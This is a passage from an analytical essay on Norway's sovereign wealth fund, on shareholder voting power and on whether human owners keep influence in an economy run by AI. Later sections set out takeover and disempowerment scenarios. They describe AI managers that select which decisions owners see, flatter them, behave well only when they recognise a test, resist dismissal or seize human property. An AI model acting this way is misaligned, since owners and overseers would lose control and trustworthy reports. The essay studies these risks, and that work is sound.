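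The fund's rules keep its stakes small. It may not own more than 10% of any listed company outside real estate, and it has to stay close to a global index chosen by the finance ministry. In October, its managers said they gave some large technology companies slightly less weight than the index does, but they have little room to reduce it further, according to 财联社's *全球最大主权财富基金三季度亏损近300亿美元，继续对大型科技股保持谨慎* (2026). In mid-2025, the fund's largest holding was Nvidia, followed by Microsoft, of which it owned about 1.35%, worth about $50 billion.

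The fund's shares are worth about $1.7 trillion. At current prices, that would buy a majority of any one company worth up to $3.3 trillion, which would let Norway choose a giant company's board. The fund instead spreads its money across the whole market and holds a small minority of each company. Norway's share of world wealth would be the same either way. The rules forbid buying such a majority because Norway's pensions would then depend on one company.

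The fund is also limited to listed companies, so although it owns shares across the stock market, it may not own a share of new kinds of capital while they are growing fastest. Anthropic's valuation, for example, had already risen enormously before its listing, and until then the fund could benefit mainly through its shares in companies such as Amazon and Google.

### Voting against Elon Musk's pay

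The fund's managers vote at thousands of shareholder meetings a year and support the board on about 95% of resolutions. Their best-known disagreement is with Tesla, which in November 2025 asked its shareholders to approve a pay award for Elon Musk in 12 parts, each worth 1% of the company's shares. If Musk met every target, the award would be worth almost $1 trillion.

The fund owned 1.14% of Tesla, worth about $11.6 billion, according to Teslarati's *Norway’s $2 trillion sovereign wealth fund*. Two days before Tesla's shareholder meeting, the fund's managers announced that they had voted against Musk's pay award because of its size, the dilution of other shareholders and Tesla's dependence on Musk. More than 75% of the votes cast were in favour, according to *Tesla Trillion* (Grogan-Fenn, 2025). The award would have passed even without Musk's own shares, according to a Fortune (2026) account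 that strongly favours it.

To defeat the award, holders of another 25% of the votes would have had to change sides, which is roughly 20 times what the fund had. More generally, if a resolution needs more than half of the votes, a shareholder who casts a fraction s of them is decisive in Banzhaf's sense only if the other shareholders' yes votes make up

between 50% − s and 50% of all votes cast

For a holder of 1.5%, the others' yes votes must fall between 48.5% and 50%. Few resolutions are that close.

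There is little sign at Tesla that an announcement by the fund persuades other shareholders, although it could. The fund also opposed Musk's 2018 award, when its stake of about 0.48% was worth roughly $250 million. That award passed with about 80% support, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s Compensation Plan Passed With 80% Support*. When Tesla asked shareholders to ratify the same award in 2024, the fund voted against it again, and it passed again. Between 2018 and 2025, the value of the fund's stake grew about 46-fold, while support for Musk's pay hardly changed.

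Semafor's *Norway investment giant opposes Musk’s $1T Tesla pay* (2025) reports that Musk sent the fund's chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, a message complaining that he had asked for a favour and been refused, and telling Tangen not to ask for one in return. The message suggests that Musk valued the fund's votes, but not that he needed them.

The fund lost other votes too. In 2024, it opposed the re-election of ExxonMobil's lead independent director after the company sued two shareholders over a climate proposal, but the director kept the seat. In December 2025, it voted against Satya Nadella as chairman of Microsoft and for a proposal that the company report on human-rights risks. Nadella kept the post and the proposal failed.

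Even so, the Tesla shares were a great success by the standard that mattered most to Norway, which was financial return. By law, the fund's aim is to earn the highest possible return at acceptable risk, and its returns pay for more than a quarter of the national budget.

### The suspension of ethical exclusions

A shareholder that cannot win a vote can still sell its shares. Since 2004, the fund has had ethical guidelines that exclude makers of products such as tobacco and certain weapons, and companies that contribute to serious abuses. An independent Council on Ethics recommended exclusions and the central bank's board decided on them. The decisions and the reasons for them were public. According to the Norwegian government's terms of reference for a review of the guidelines, *Vedlegg II til kongelig resolusjon 7. november 2025* (2025), the fund had excluded 180 companies by November 2025,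 and many other investors followed its decisions.

The fund's sale of its shares in the American manufacturer Caterpillar in August 2025 prompted the review. The fund sold the shares because the Israeli authorities were using Caterpillar's bulldozers in Gaza and the West Bank. The US State Department said it was "very troubled" by the sale, according to Reuters' *Norway pauses wealth fund’s ethical divestments*. Norway's finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, feared that the same reasoning would apply to Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which sell computing services to Israel. The technology shares at stake were worth as much as $230 billion, or about 11% of the fund, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025).

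On 4 November 2025, parliament voted 85 to 17 to have the rules rewritten, and the government suspended new exclusions in the meantime. Cecilie Hellestveit, who resigned from the Council on Ethics in protest, told Bloomberg that the technology shares had never been at risk and that the decision "had no root in reality" (*Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren’t at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says*, 2025). If she is right, Norway suspended its strongest sanction to prevent a sale of technology shares that was not about to be demanded.

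The review committee, led by the former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem, reported on 15 October 2026. It proposed that the fund normally try to influence a company as a shareholder first and exclude it only if that fails, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). The council would still assess companies but would no longer recommend what to do about them. *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* (Tollersrud, 2026) reports that the council's advice to the central bank would also become confidential, although the bank would still publish exclusions and the reasons for them. The fund would again be allowed to invest in makers of nuclear weapons in allied countries such as the United States.

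Two of the proposals would particularly help large technology companies. In *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?*, a critical opinion piece, Schjerva (2026) points out that before excluding a company, the central bank would have to consider whether the fund would remain broadly diversified and whether a foreign government might retaliate by restricting the fund's access to markets. The first consideration makes some companies "too big to exclude", in Schjerva's phrase, and the second protects companies based in powerful countries.

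The government has not adopted any of this. A public consultation comes first, followed by a government proposal, according to News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026).

### Who influenced whom

Norway had been bolder in 2006, when it excluded Walmart, then the world's largest retailer, from the fund over labour conditions. It kept to the decision for 13 years, although the American ambassador objected. But Walmart made up only about 0.2% of the fund, compared with 11% for the technology shares at stake in 2025.

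Index investing makes this imbalance grow. Suppose the fund owns 1.5% of every company, and one company makes up 5% of the stock market's value. If that company's share price triples while others stay the same, the company makes up 13.6% of the value of both the market and the fund's shares. The fund still has 1.5% of the company's votes, so its ability to influence the company has not changed, but giving up its stake would now mean selling 13.6% of its stock portfolio instead of 5%.

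That step could be expensive. If American technology shares kept beating the market by about 4 percentage points a year, as they have in the past, leaving out 11% of the fund would cost it roughly 0.45% a year, or 99 billion kroner. That is about 15% of what Norway's budget rule lets the government spend from the fund each year, which is about 3% of the fund, or 660 billion kroner. Past returns are a poor forecast, and if AI shares are in a bubble, selling them would save Norway money. Still, a finance minister who has to fund pensions will worry about losing returns.

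So the companies had influence over Norway, possibly without doing anything to get it. The United States government had influence too. More than half of the fund is invested in the United States, which leaves Norway exposed in the way Russia was at Euroclear, although Norway and the United States are allies. According to Devdiscourse's *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad*, Norway's central bank governor, Ida Wolden Bache, said that some ways of managing the fund might strengthen confidence in it at home "while weakening its position and investment opportunities abroad". An earlier Norwegian committee concluded in 2022 that the fund's success depends on other governments seeing it as a purely financial investor, which suggests that Norway keeps its wealth partly by not using it for influence.

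The Caterpillar sale does show that Norway had some influence to give up. The State Department would probably not have been troubled by the sale if nobody paid attention to what Norway did. Norway could embarrass a company, and perhaps prompt other investors to sell, but doing this was riskiest with the companies that mattered most.

### When large investors vote together

Norway's experience might reflect only the size of its stakes. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimate that the three largest index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together cast about 25% of the votes at large American companies. When all three vote the same way, they decide any resolution that gets between 25% and 50% of the total vote from other shareholders. That range is about 17 times as wide as it is for a shareholder with 1.5% of the votes.

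The campaign for "proxy access", the right of long-term shareholders to put their own board candidates on the company's ballot, illustrates the difference. In 2012, Norway's fund proposed it at several American companies and lost, with about a third of the votes. In late 2014, New York City's comptroller, who oversees the city's pension funds, proposed it at 75 companies at once. Large investors including BlackRock and State Street generally supported it. Most of the proposals that came to a vote passed, and many other companies gave in before a vote was held. By 2018, about 70% of the companies in the S&P 500 had adopted it.

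The three managers also campaigned from 2017 for more women on boards, and voted against directors at companies that had none. Todd Gormley and colleagues estimated that the campaigns led American companies to add at least 2.5 times as many female directors in 2019 as in 2016. In 2021, the investment firm Engine No. 1 won three of ExxonMobil's 12 board seats. It owned just 0.02% of the company, so its own wealth had almost no effect on the result. It won because all three managers, which were much larger shareholders, backed some of its candidates.

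These successes were real, but most involved requests that an outsider could easily check, such as the number of women on a board or the wording of a company's rules. Changing what a company does is harder. Two years after the vote at ExxonMobil, the company agreed to buy the oil producer Pioneer for about $60 billion. Shareholders have also hardly ever used proxy access to nominate anyone. People who own shares in AI-run companies might likewise get a new director or a published safety report and still have little effect on how those companies train or use their AI systems.

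Researchers also disagree about what index investors do when they are not campaigning. Ian Appel, Todd Gormley and Donald Keim compared companies just above and just below the cutoff between two stock indices. These companies are otherwise similar, but index funds own different amounts of them. They found that more index ownership led to more independent directors and fewer takeover defences. Cornelius Schmidt and Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, who also studied changes in index membership, found that more index ownership led to more powerful chief executives and fewer new independent directors. Davidson Heath and colleagues found that index funds are more likely than active funds to vote with management.

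Governments can also restrict shareholders' influence. In February 2025, the US securities regulator said in new guidance that large investors that press companies too hard may lose access to the simpler reporting rules for passive shareholders. BlackRock and Vanguard temporarily stopped meeting companies while they worked out what the guidance meant.

### Ways to give citizens a stake in an automated economy

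If machines do most of the work, governments may want to give everyone some of the income from capital. Trammell and Ho order the main proposals by how much control each would give citizens over the capital itself.

| Arrangement | What citizens receive | Their control over the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | None |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the government | They elect the politicians who tax and regulate companies |
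| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends or services from capital the state owns | The state also votes as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | They vote and collect dividends themselves |
| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Equipment of their own, with a device that controls it | They can redirect it, shut it down or destroy it |

People usually worry that a basic income would depend on the state continuing to support people whose labour it no longer needs. Workers in industrial countries could strike, which may be one reason they won the vote and the welfare state. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic, because every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour it does not value highly, especially the elderly. They note that nobody proposes relying on philanthropy, which lasts only as long as the owners keep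 expecting it of one another.

They rank a sovereign wealth fund slightly above basic income because a state that owns shares can influence a company, and collect its dividends, even if the company moves abroad. Norway has collected the dividends but has had much less influence, and a citizens' fund modelled on it would probably have the same problem. A fund with 20% or 30% of the votes in every company would have more influence, unless founders held shares with extra votes. But the more of the country's budget such a fund paid for, the more reluctant the government might be to confront the companies that earned the money.

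Under universal basic capital, citizens would own shares directly instead of through the government. If Norway divided the fund's shares equally among its 5.6 million people, each person would receive shares worth about 2.8 million kroner, or $300,000. No minister could then stop people from selling shares for ethical reasons, and a foreign government would have no single official to pressure. However, small shareholders in the United States vote only about 30% of their shares. If Norwegians did the same, they would own 1.5% of each company but vote less than 0.5% of its shares. They could hand their votes to fund managers, but those managers would then have the control that the policy was meant to give to citizens.

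Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state might provide capital instead of cash that people could invest. First, people might save too little. Second, widespread ownership might protect everyone from a few very powerful owners, a benefit that no individual buyer would take into account. Third, a large fund can invest more cheaply and vote its shares as a block. The third reason favours a sovereign fund over individual holdings, while the second could favour either, depending on whether people fear rich owners or their own government more.

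Kill switches would give people a power more like the power to strike. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that building ways to destroy critical infrastructure would be immensely risky. They include it to show how far control over capital could go.

A switch gives its owners more influence when the equipment it controls is harder to replace. Suppose citizens own 10 of an economy's 100 data centres. If the other 90 have spare capacity, citizens who switch theirs off lose their own income while everyone else carries on. If the citizens own the one substation that supplies all 100, they can shut down every data centre. The substation might have the same market value as the 10 data centres or a much lower one, so the citizens' share of wealth would not show this difference in influence. Christiano's warning about holders of 1% who threaten to destroy everything applies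 here too, but with humans making the threat. The threat would work only until the AI systems running the economy had built a second substation or learned to disable the switch.

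## Human owners of an economy run by AI systems

Giving every citizen shares in companies would spread ownership widely, but ownership might not mean much once AI systems did nearly all the work and made nearly all the management decisions. People would still legally own the companies, so humanity's legal share of wealth would stay close to 100%. Some economists and AI researchers expect this legal ownership to last and to keep the owners comfortable. Others expect it to become a formality or disappear.

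### Christiano's model of capital accumulation

In a simple model Paul Christiano set out in 2014, next year's resources come mostly from this year's, and whoever controls resources now also controls what they produce. If everyone reinvested everything, total resources would grow but nobody's share would change. In practice some people spend part of what they have, so their share shrinks until very patient investors hold nearly everything. After that, shares stay fixed for as long as those investors remain patient, and a windfall of 1% of the world's resources remains about 1% of the total for a very long time.

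Christiano thought this model fitted the past badly, because the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago seems to have had only a small or unpredictable effect on today's world. He explained that people have been the most important resource, and nobody, however wealthy, can control the next generation of people. Whoever produces a machine, however, can own and control it. If cheap machine intelligence pushed wages below the cost of living, most value would lie in machines, land, natural resources and ideas, and the model might start to fit.

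In this model, a set of values "controls" a resource if the resource serves those values. An owner whose machines pursue some other aim does not control them in this sense, even if the owner holds legal title to them. So the model predicts that shares of influence will persist, but it predicts the same for shares of wealth only if owners can direct what they own. Christiano also thought that influence might shift considerably during the transition, perhaps in large part to machines with alien values.

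### Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*

Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), start from Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality grows indefinitely unless something interrupts it, such as a large war or a spendthrift heir. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital and labour complement each other. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer. So as rich people accumulated more capital, its return fell and wages rose, which kept capital's share of income in developed countries between about 20% and 40%.

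Robots that could do every job would remove this limit. They would stay useful as they multiplied, because they would not need extra human workers, and the share of income going to their owners would rise towards 100%. Trammell and Patel conclude that nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who started richest, saved most and bound their heirs to keep saving, provided they also took roughly the right amount of risk.

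The right amount to stake is the one that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which is known as the Kelly rule. Suppose a yearly bet returns three times the stake half of the time and nothing the other half. Staking everything gives the highest average result, but a single loss ruins the investor. For this bet, the Kelly rule is to stake a quarter of one's wealth. A win then multiplies wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.75, so one of each leaves 1.125 times the original sum, or growth of about 6% a year. Investors who regularly stake more than half their wealth lose money over time, and the wealth of very cautious investors grows more slowly than it would under the Kelly rule. If people told their AI managers to play safe while other AI-run funds followed the Kelly rule, the cautious people would gradually lose their share.

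The essay is about inequality among people. It is relevant here because its model doesn't include AI systems as owners, though it discusses charitable trusts as a growing class of owners. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that the conclusion follows from the assumptions but objects to the assumptions, several of which he says the essay leaves unstated. They include that humans remain the main holders of capital, that they can make sensible investment decisions even though AI systems far outthink them, and that private property survives indefinitely and at any scale, up to the ownership of galaxies.

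Mowshowitz also argues that if AI systems are allowed to own property, they will end up with all the capital because they will be the best investors, and that if they aren't, they will struggle to trade and the property system will stop working properly. The second claim is less convincing, because AI systems can trade through companies that humans own, as in the A-corp proposal.

Trammell and Patel address one political objection, that people whose labour is worthless will lose the vote. They reply that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and that society could deliberately keep some of that power widely shared. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how humans might lose influence step by step, answered in a comment on the essay that engineered viruses threaten people much more than a state that runs on machines. A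 state that feared such attacks would also have a reason to want fewer free people.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that capital's share would reach 100%. For that to happen, either machines would have to replace people perfectly in every task, or capital would have to keep earning more than savers require, no matter how much of it accumulated. Shortages of land or energy could prevent that, as could rapid progress, which makes last year's machines obsolete and raises the return that investors need. Capital's share might instead settle at 60% or 70%. In that case people could still withhold their labour, which would give them influence that their wealth doesn't measure.

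### How unequal growth changes shares

Shares persist in these models only if everyone's capital grows at the same rate. Suppose AI systems hold 1% of all wealth and humans hold 99%. If AI-held capital grows at a rate g a year and human-held capital at a rate h, then after t years

AI wealth / human wealth = (1/99) × ((1 + g)/(1 + h))ᵗ

AI systems hold half of everything when this ratio reaches 1, which happens after

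t = ln 99 / ln((1 + g)/(1 + h))

If AI systems start with 1% as much capital as humans, and their capital grows by 10% a year while human-held capital grows by 7%, the ratio of AI-held to human-held capital rises by 2.8% a year and the two are equal after about 166 years. If the growth rates are 100% and 50%, the ratio rises by a third each year and the two are equal after about 16 years.

| Yearly growth (AI-held, human-held) | AI share reaches 10% | 50% | 99% |
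|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 7% | 87 years | 166 years | 332 years |
| 100%, 50% | 8 years | 16 years | 32 years |

By the time the two sides hold equal wealth, human wealth has grown to about 75,000 times its starting level in the slower economy and about 650 times in the faster one.

This can happen even if AI systems are no better at investing than people. If both earn 10% but people spend enough to reduce their wealth's growth to 7%, the result is the same. The arithmetic also applies when wealth is counted by who controls it, if AI-run companies reinvest more than people do.

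AI systems cannot own wealth under present law. Beren Millidge argues that independent AI agents would build up capital anyway, because human owners could not capture all the value the agents created. If 1% of human holdings passed to the agents in each round of growth and none returned, the human share of wealth would fall to half after 69 rounds.

Wealth could also flow the other way, however. Suppose humans lose a fraction x of their wealth to AI systems in each round, and governments take a fraction y of AI wealth and give it to people. The human share then settles at

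y / (x + y)

With a leak of 1% and a tax of 9%, humans keep 90% of world wealth indefinitely, but without the tax their share falls towards zero. The long-run share therefore depends on whether human governments can still collect the tax, and we cannot infer that from differences in investment returns.

### The case that AI systems would respect human property

The economist Robin Hanson argues that people should care more about whether AI systems obey the law than about what those systems value. He compares this to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell and mainly need neighbours who will leave their savings alone. If AI systems settle disputes with humans under the same law that they use among themselves, Hanson expects people to live comfortably on investment income, though without a central role. He argues in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that modest savings today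 could support many descendants if property rights are secure later. Richer neighbours might still outbid those descendants for scarce things such as sea views.

Matthew Barnett, of the AI startup Mechanize, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing two options for an AI system, which could try to seize everything or get rich through trade and law. Seizure means conflict, which wastes resources and may fail, especially if many AI systems of similar strength compete with one another. Humans are weak enough to defeat easily, but for the same reason defeating them achieves little. Barnett therefore thinks humans could keep a lot of wealth while becoming fairly powerless beside AI systems. On that view, humanity's share of wealth could greatly overstate its influence.

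Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* argues in more detail that theft would harm the thieves. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and would easily win a war over it. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards, and people would stop working and investing. Similarly, if AI systems took everything from humans, each system would have reason to fear being next. This would be true even if humans did nothing useful and lived entirely on income from their property.

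Assadi says the argument fails if a single AI system overtakes everyone else, because that system would have nobody to reassure. It also fails if AI systems coordinate so well that they no longer need property rights, or if they agree to respect only one another's property. He considers all three unlikely. He puts the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5% to 10%, and expects AI systems to have trouble making credible promises to each other because neural networks are hard to interpret. He adds that the property of a man who sells ice cream on a beach is safe even though Amazon is far better at organising than he is.

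The agreement among AI systems is the weakest point. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that people who see a farmer take a hen's eggs don't conclude that the farmer will rob other people. AI systems, unlike humans, might be able to inspect one another's minds for honesty, or build a new system together that they all trusted. The supplement also describes an imaginary city where mice legally own most of the property and make all the big decisions, and predicts that people would soon be running the city. Mowshowitz expects something similar, because groups that had wealth but little power have often lost their property while everyone else kept theirs.

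States have managed to take or freeze the property of a single owner. Other companies in Russia kept their shareholders after the state broke up Yukos, and other countries kept reserves in Europe after the freeze on Russia's. But taking every human's property at once might be much more disruptive, particularly if people and AI systems owned things together.

The strength of the deterrent also depends on how much AI systems own themselves. Suppose they expect that seizing human property would cost them a fraction c of their own wealth, through disorder and later seizures. Seizing then pays if

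human wealth > c × AI wealth

If humans own 95 units of wealth and AI systems own 5, the AI systems could gain 95 by seizing human wealth and lose at most 5. If humans own 5 and AI systems own 95, the AI systems come out ahead only if c, the fraction of their own wealth they would lose by seizing, is below 5/95, or about 5%. By this argument, shared property law protects human wealth best when humans own a small part of the total. While humans own everything, AI systems have no property of their own to protect.

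This is why Assadi wants to let AI systems own property. Salib and Goldstein (2026) also propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and bring lawsuits, to reduce the risk of a catastrophic conflict with humans. Either reform would reduce humanity's share by title to below 100% in the hope of making the remaining share more secure. Millidge instead recommends preventing AI populations that can trade and support themselves independently.

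### Owners who cannot direct their companies

Even if people keep their property, owning it may no longer let them decide much. Millidge compares humans with landowners in the Industrial Revolution, and also argues that shareholders already have limited power over managers, who run the company every day and understand it much better. A shareholder with a stake in thousands of companies has little reason to study any one of them, and can usually only prevent the worst abuses. AI managers would widen the gap, since they might work faster than their owners, coordinate better and run industries that no person understood. Millidge thinks humans could pass the point of no return well before they lost legal ownership of their property.

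Suppose an owner can properly review one decision an hour, or about 2,000 in a working year. If AI managers make a million decisions that year, the owner can review 0.2% of them, and the managers may also choose which ones to show.

Owners may not need to review decisions, though. People who own index funds know almost nothing about most of the companies they hold, yet they still receive dividends. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that AI systems could invest on people's behalf and tell them truthfully what was in their interests. Handing over decisions to a loyal and more competent agent could even increase a person's effective control. Davidson also sees no competitive pressure for AI systems to own capital themselves, because a person could let an AI system make money with no oversight and still keep the profits.

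That last point is a good reason to expect humans to keep their titles to property, but it also describes an owner who has stopped directing anything. The owner's influence would then depend entirely on the AI system's loyalty. Davidson accepts this, and his argument assumes developers have largely solved the problem of making AI systems do what people want. If they have, he guesses that all humans losing power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Such concentration would be terrible for most people but would leave humanity's total influence largely intact.

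Davidson also describes how his own view could turn out wrong. People might come to think that AI systems deserve a growing part of the economy for their own projects, even pointless ones. People might also prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down what they are losing. Some careful investors would keep their share, but their number would keep falling. People would be giving their influence away, without any AI system having to steal anything.

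### Growing richer while losing influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the economy serves people largely because companies need them as workers and customers. Consumer spending is around 70% of American output, and pay for labour has been around 60% for over a century. If AI systems replaced the workers, and people had relatively less to spend, companies would have less reason to produce what people want.

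In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, people keep substantial wealth and may live better than before, through investments or government payments, but they lose influence relative to AI systems. The economy looks healthy because output grows quickly, but a growing share of that output goes into computing infrastructure and calculations that serve no human purpose.

For example, suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people decide how to spend 70 of them. Later it produces 10,000 units a year. People decide how to spend 700, and AI managers reinvest the other 9,300. People consume ten times as much, but they now direct 7% of output instead of 70%. If they own all the companies, their share of wealth by legal ownership is 100% both times.

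The fall from 70% to 7% does not by itself prove a loss of influence, because patient owners in Christiano's model would also reinvest nearly everything, and might tell their AI managers to do so. People's influence depends on whether they could have spent 5,000 if they had wanted to.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. People who owned farms and power stations would be partly protected, because they would also receive the higher prices. People without assets would not be protected, nor would owners whose managers ignored them.

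### Money that AI agents direct today

In a few businesses, an AI agent already makes most of the decisions while people own the assets. According to *World's first AI store manager* (2026), an agent called Luna received $100,000, signed a lease on a shop in San Francisco, negotiated with suppliers and hired staff. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that in August 2026 Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, although it had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. In September, a visitor found no customers in the shop, which was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

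Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, also gave an agent called Mona $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm. By May, the café had made $5,700 in sales and spent over $16,000 (Landymore, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, 2026). Mona arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, apparently because it had forgotten its earlier orders. Some of the spending was for setup, so the early losses may exaggerate how badly the café was doing.

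A much smaller experiment began with $100. A person set up the accounts, because an AI system cannot legally do so, and gave the AI agent a prepaid card. The agent had made no sales by the end of its second day, according to its own log in Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk*.

These three budgets total $121,100, about one five-billionth of McKinsey's estimate of world wealth. The total for all AI agents must be far higher, because companies also delegate some trading, purchasing and logistics to software. National accounts do not show that total, because they do not record who makes a company's decisions. AI systems are also improving quickly, so a café's losses in spring 2026 are weak evidence of how well later agents will run businesses.

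The experiments do show how far control can be separated from ownership, even on a small scale. Journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded an AI shopkeeper to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The journalists didn't own the goods or have any authority over the shopkeeper, but they had more influence over what happened to the stock than its owners did, although the owners could have switched the AI off.

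### Laws on AI ownership

The law generally divides the world into subjects, which have rights and duties, and objects, which do not. Companies are subjects even though they are not people. Robots are objects, so they cannot carry out legal transactions of their own, as the Oxford Martin School's *Law-abiding robots?* explains.

The US states of Idaho and Utah passed laws in 2022 and 2024, respectively, that explicitly deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by barring AI systems from owning property and from serving as company directors or managers. The bill would address control as well as ownership, but only formally, because a human director could comply with it while approving everything an AI system recommended.

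If Assadi is right, laws like these also give AI systems less reason to protect the property system.

### How to tell whether titles still carry influence

The optimists and pessimists disagree less than they seem to. The optimists, Hanson and Barnett, mainly claim that AI systems would leave human property alone, while the pessimists, Millidge and Kulveit, mainly claim that owning the property would not let people decide what happens. Both claims could be true, in which case humanity's measured share of wealth would stay at 100% even though people could not decide what happens.

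Routine dividends would not show that human owners have influence over their AI managers, because the managers might pay dividends to keep owners quiet or because the payments cost them little. The most useful evidence would be whether the managers comply when owners want something the managers would not otherwise do.

| What happens | If owners still have influence | If their titles are empty |
|---|---|---|
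| Owners demand a much larger payout than planned | The money arrives on time | Managers delay it or pay what they had already planned |
| Owners dismiss an AI manager | A replacement follows the owners' instructions | The old manager stays, or its replacement carries on with the same plans |
| A court rules against an AI-run company | The company complies even at high cost | It complies only when that is cheap |
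| Owners of similar companies want different things | The companies behave differently | The companies behave alike |

Researchers could measure the last of these. Suppose the owners of one group of companies want only profit, while the owners of a similar group want to set aside 10% of their land for wildlife. If the first group sets aside none and the second sets aside 8%, then

influence = difference in what the companies do / difference in what the owners want = 8/10 = 0.8

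If the second group sets aside only 1%, the figure is 0.1. Investors tend to choose companies that already suit them, which would make this figure too high. Inheritance offers a fairer comparison, because shares sometimes pass to heirs who want something quite different. Researchers could check whether the company changed course after they inherited.

The requests would have to be large, because an AI manager that wanted to keep control might agree to protect some land but refuse to move half of its computing power from its own projects to medical research. It might also behave well if it recognised a test, so owners would learn more from a request they meant seriously, although by then a refusal could do a lot of harm.

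The best evidence of whether AI systems respect human property would be how they treat owners who cannot defend themselves, such as shareholders who are very old, own too little to justify a lawsuit, or have forgotten that they own anything. On Hanson's view, AI-run companies would keep crediting these people with their dividends and hand over the money when they or their heirs asked. If the companies paid only the owners who could cause trouble, even those owners would have reason to worry about what would happen once they became weak.
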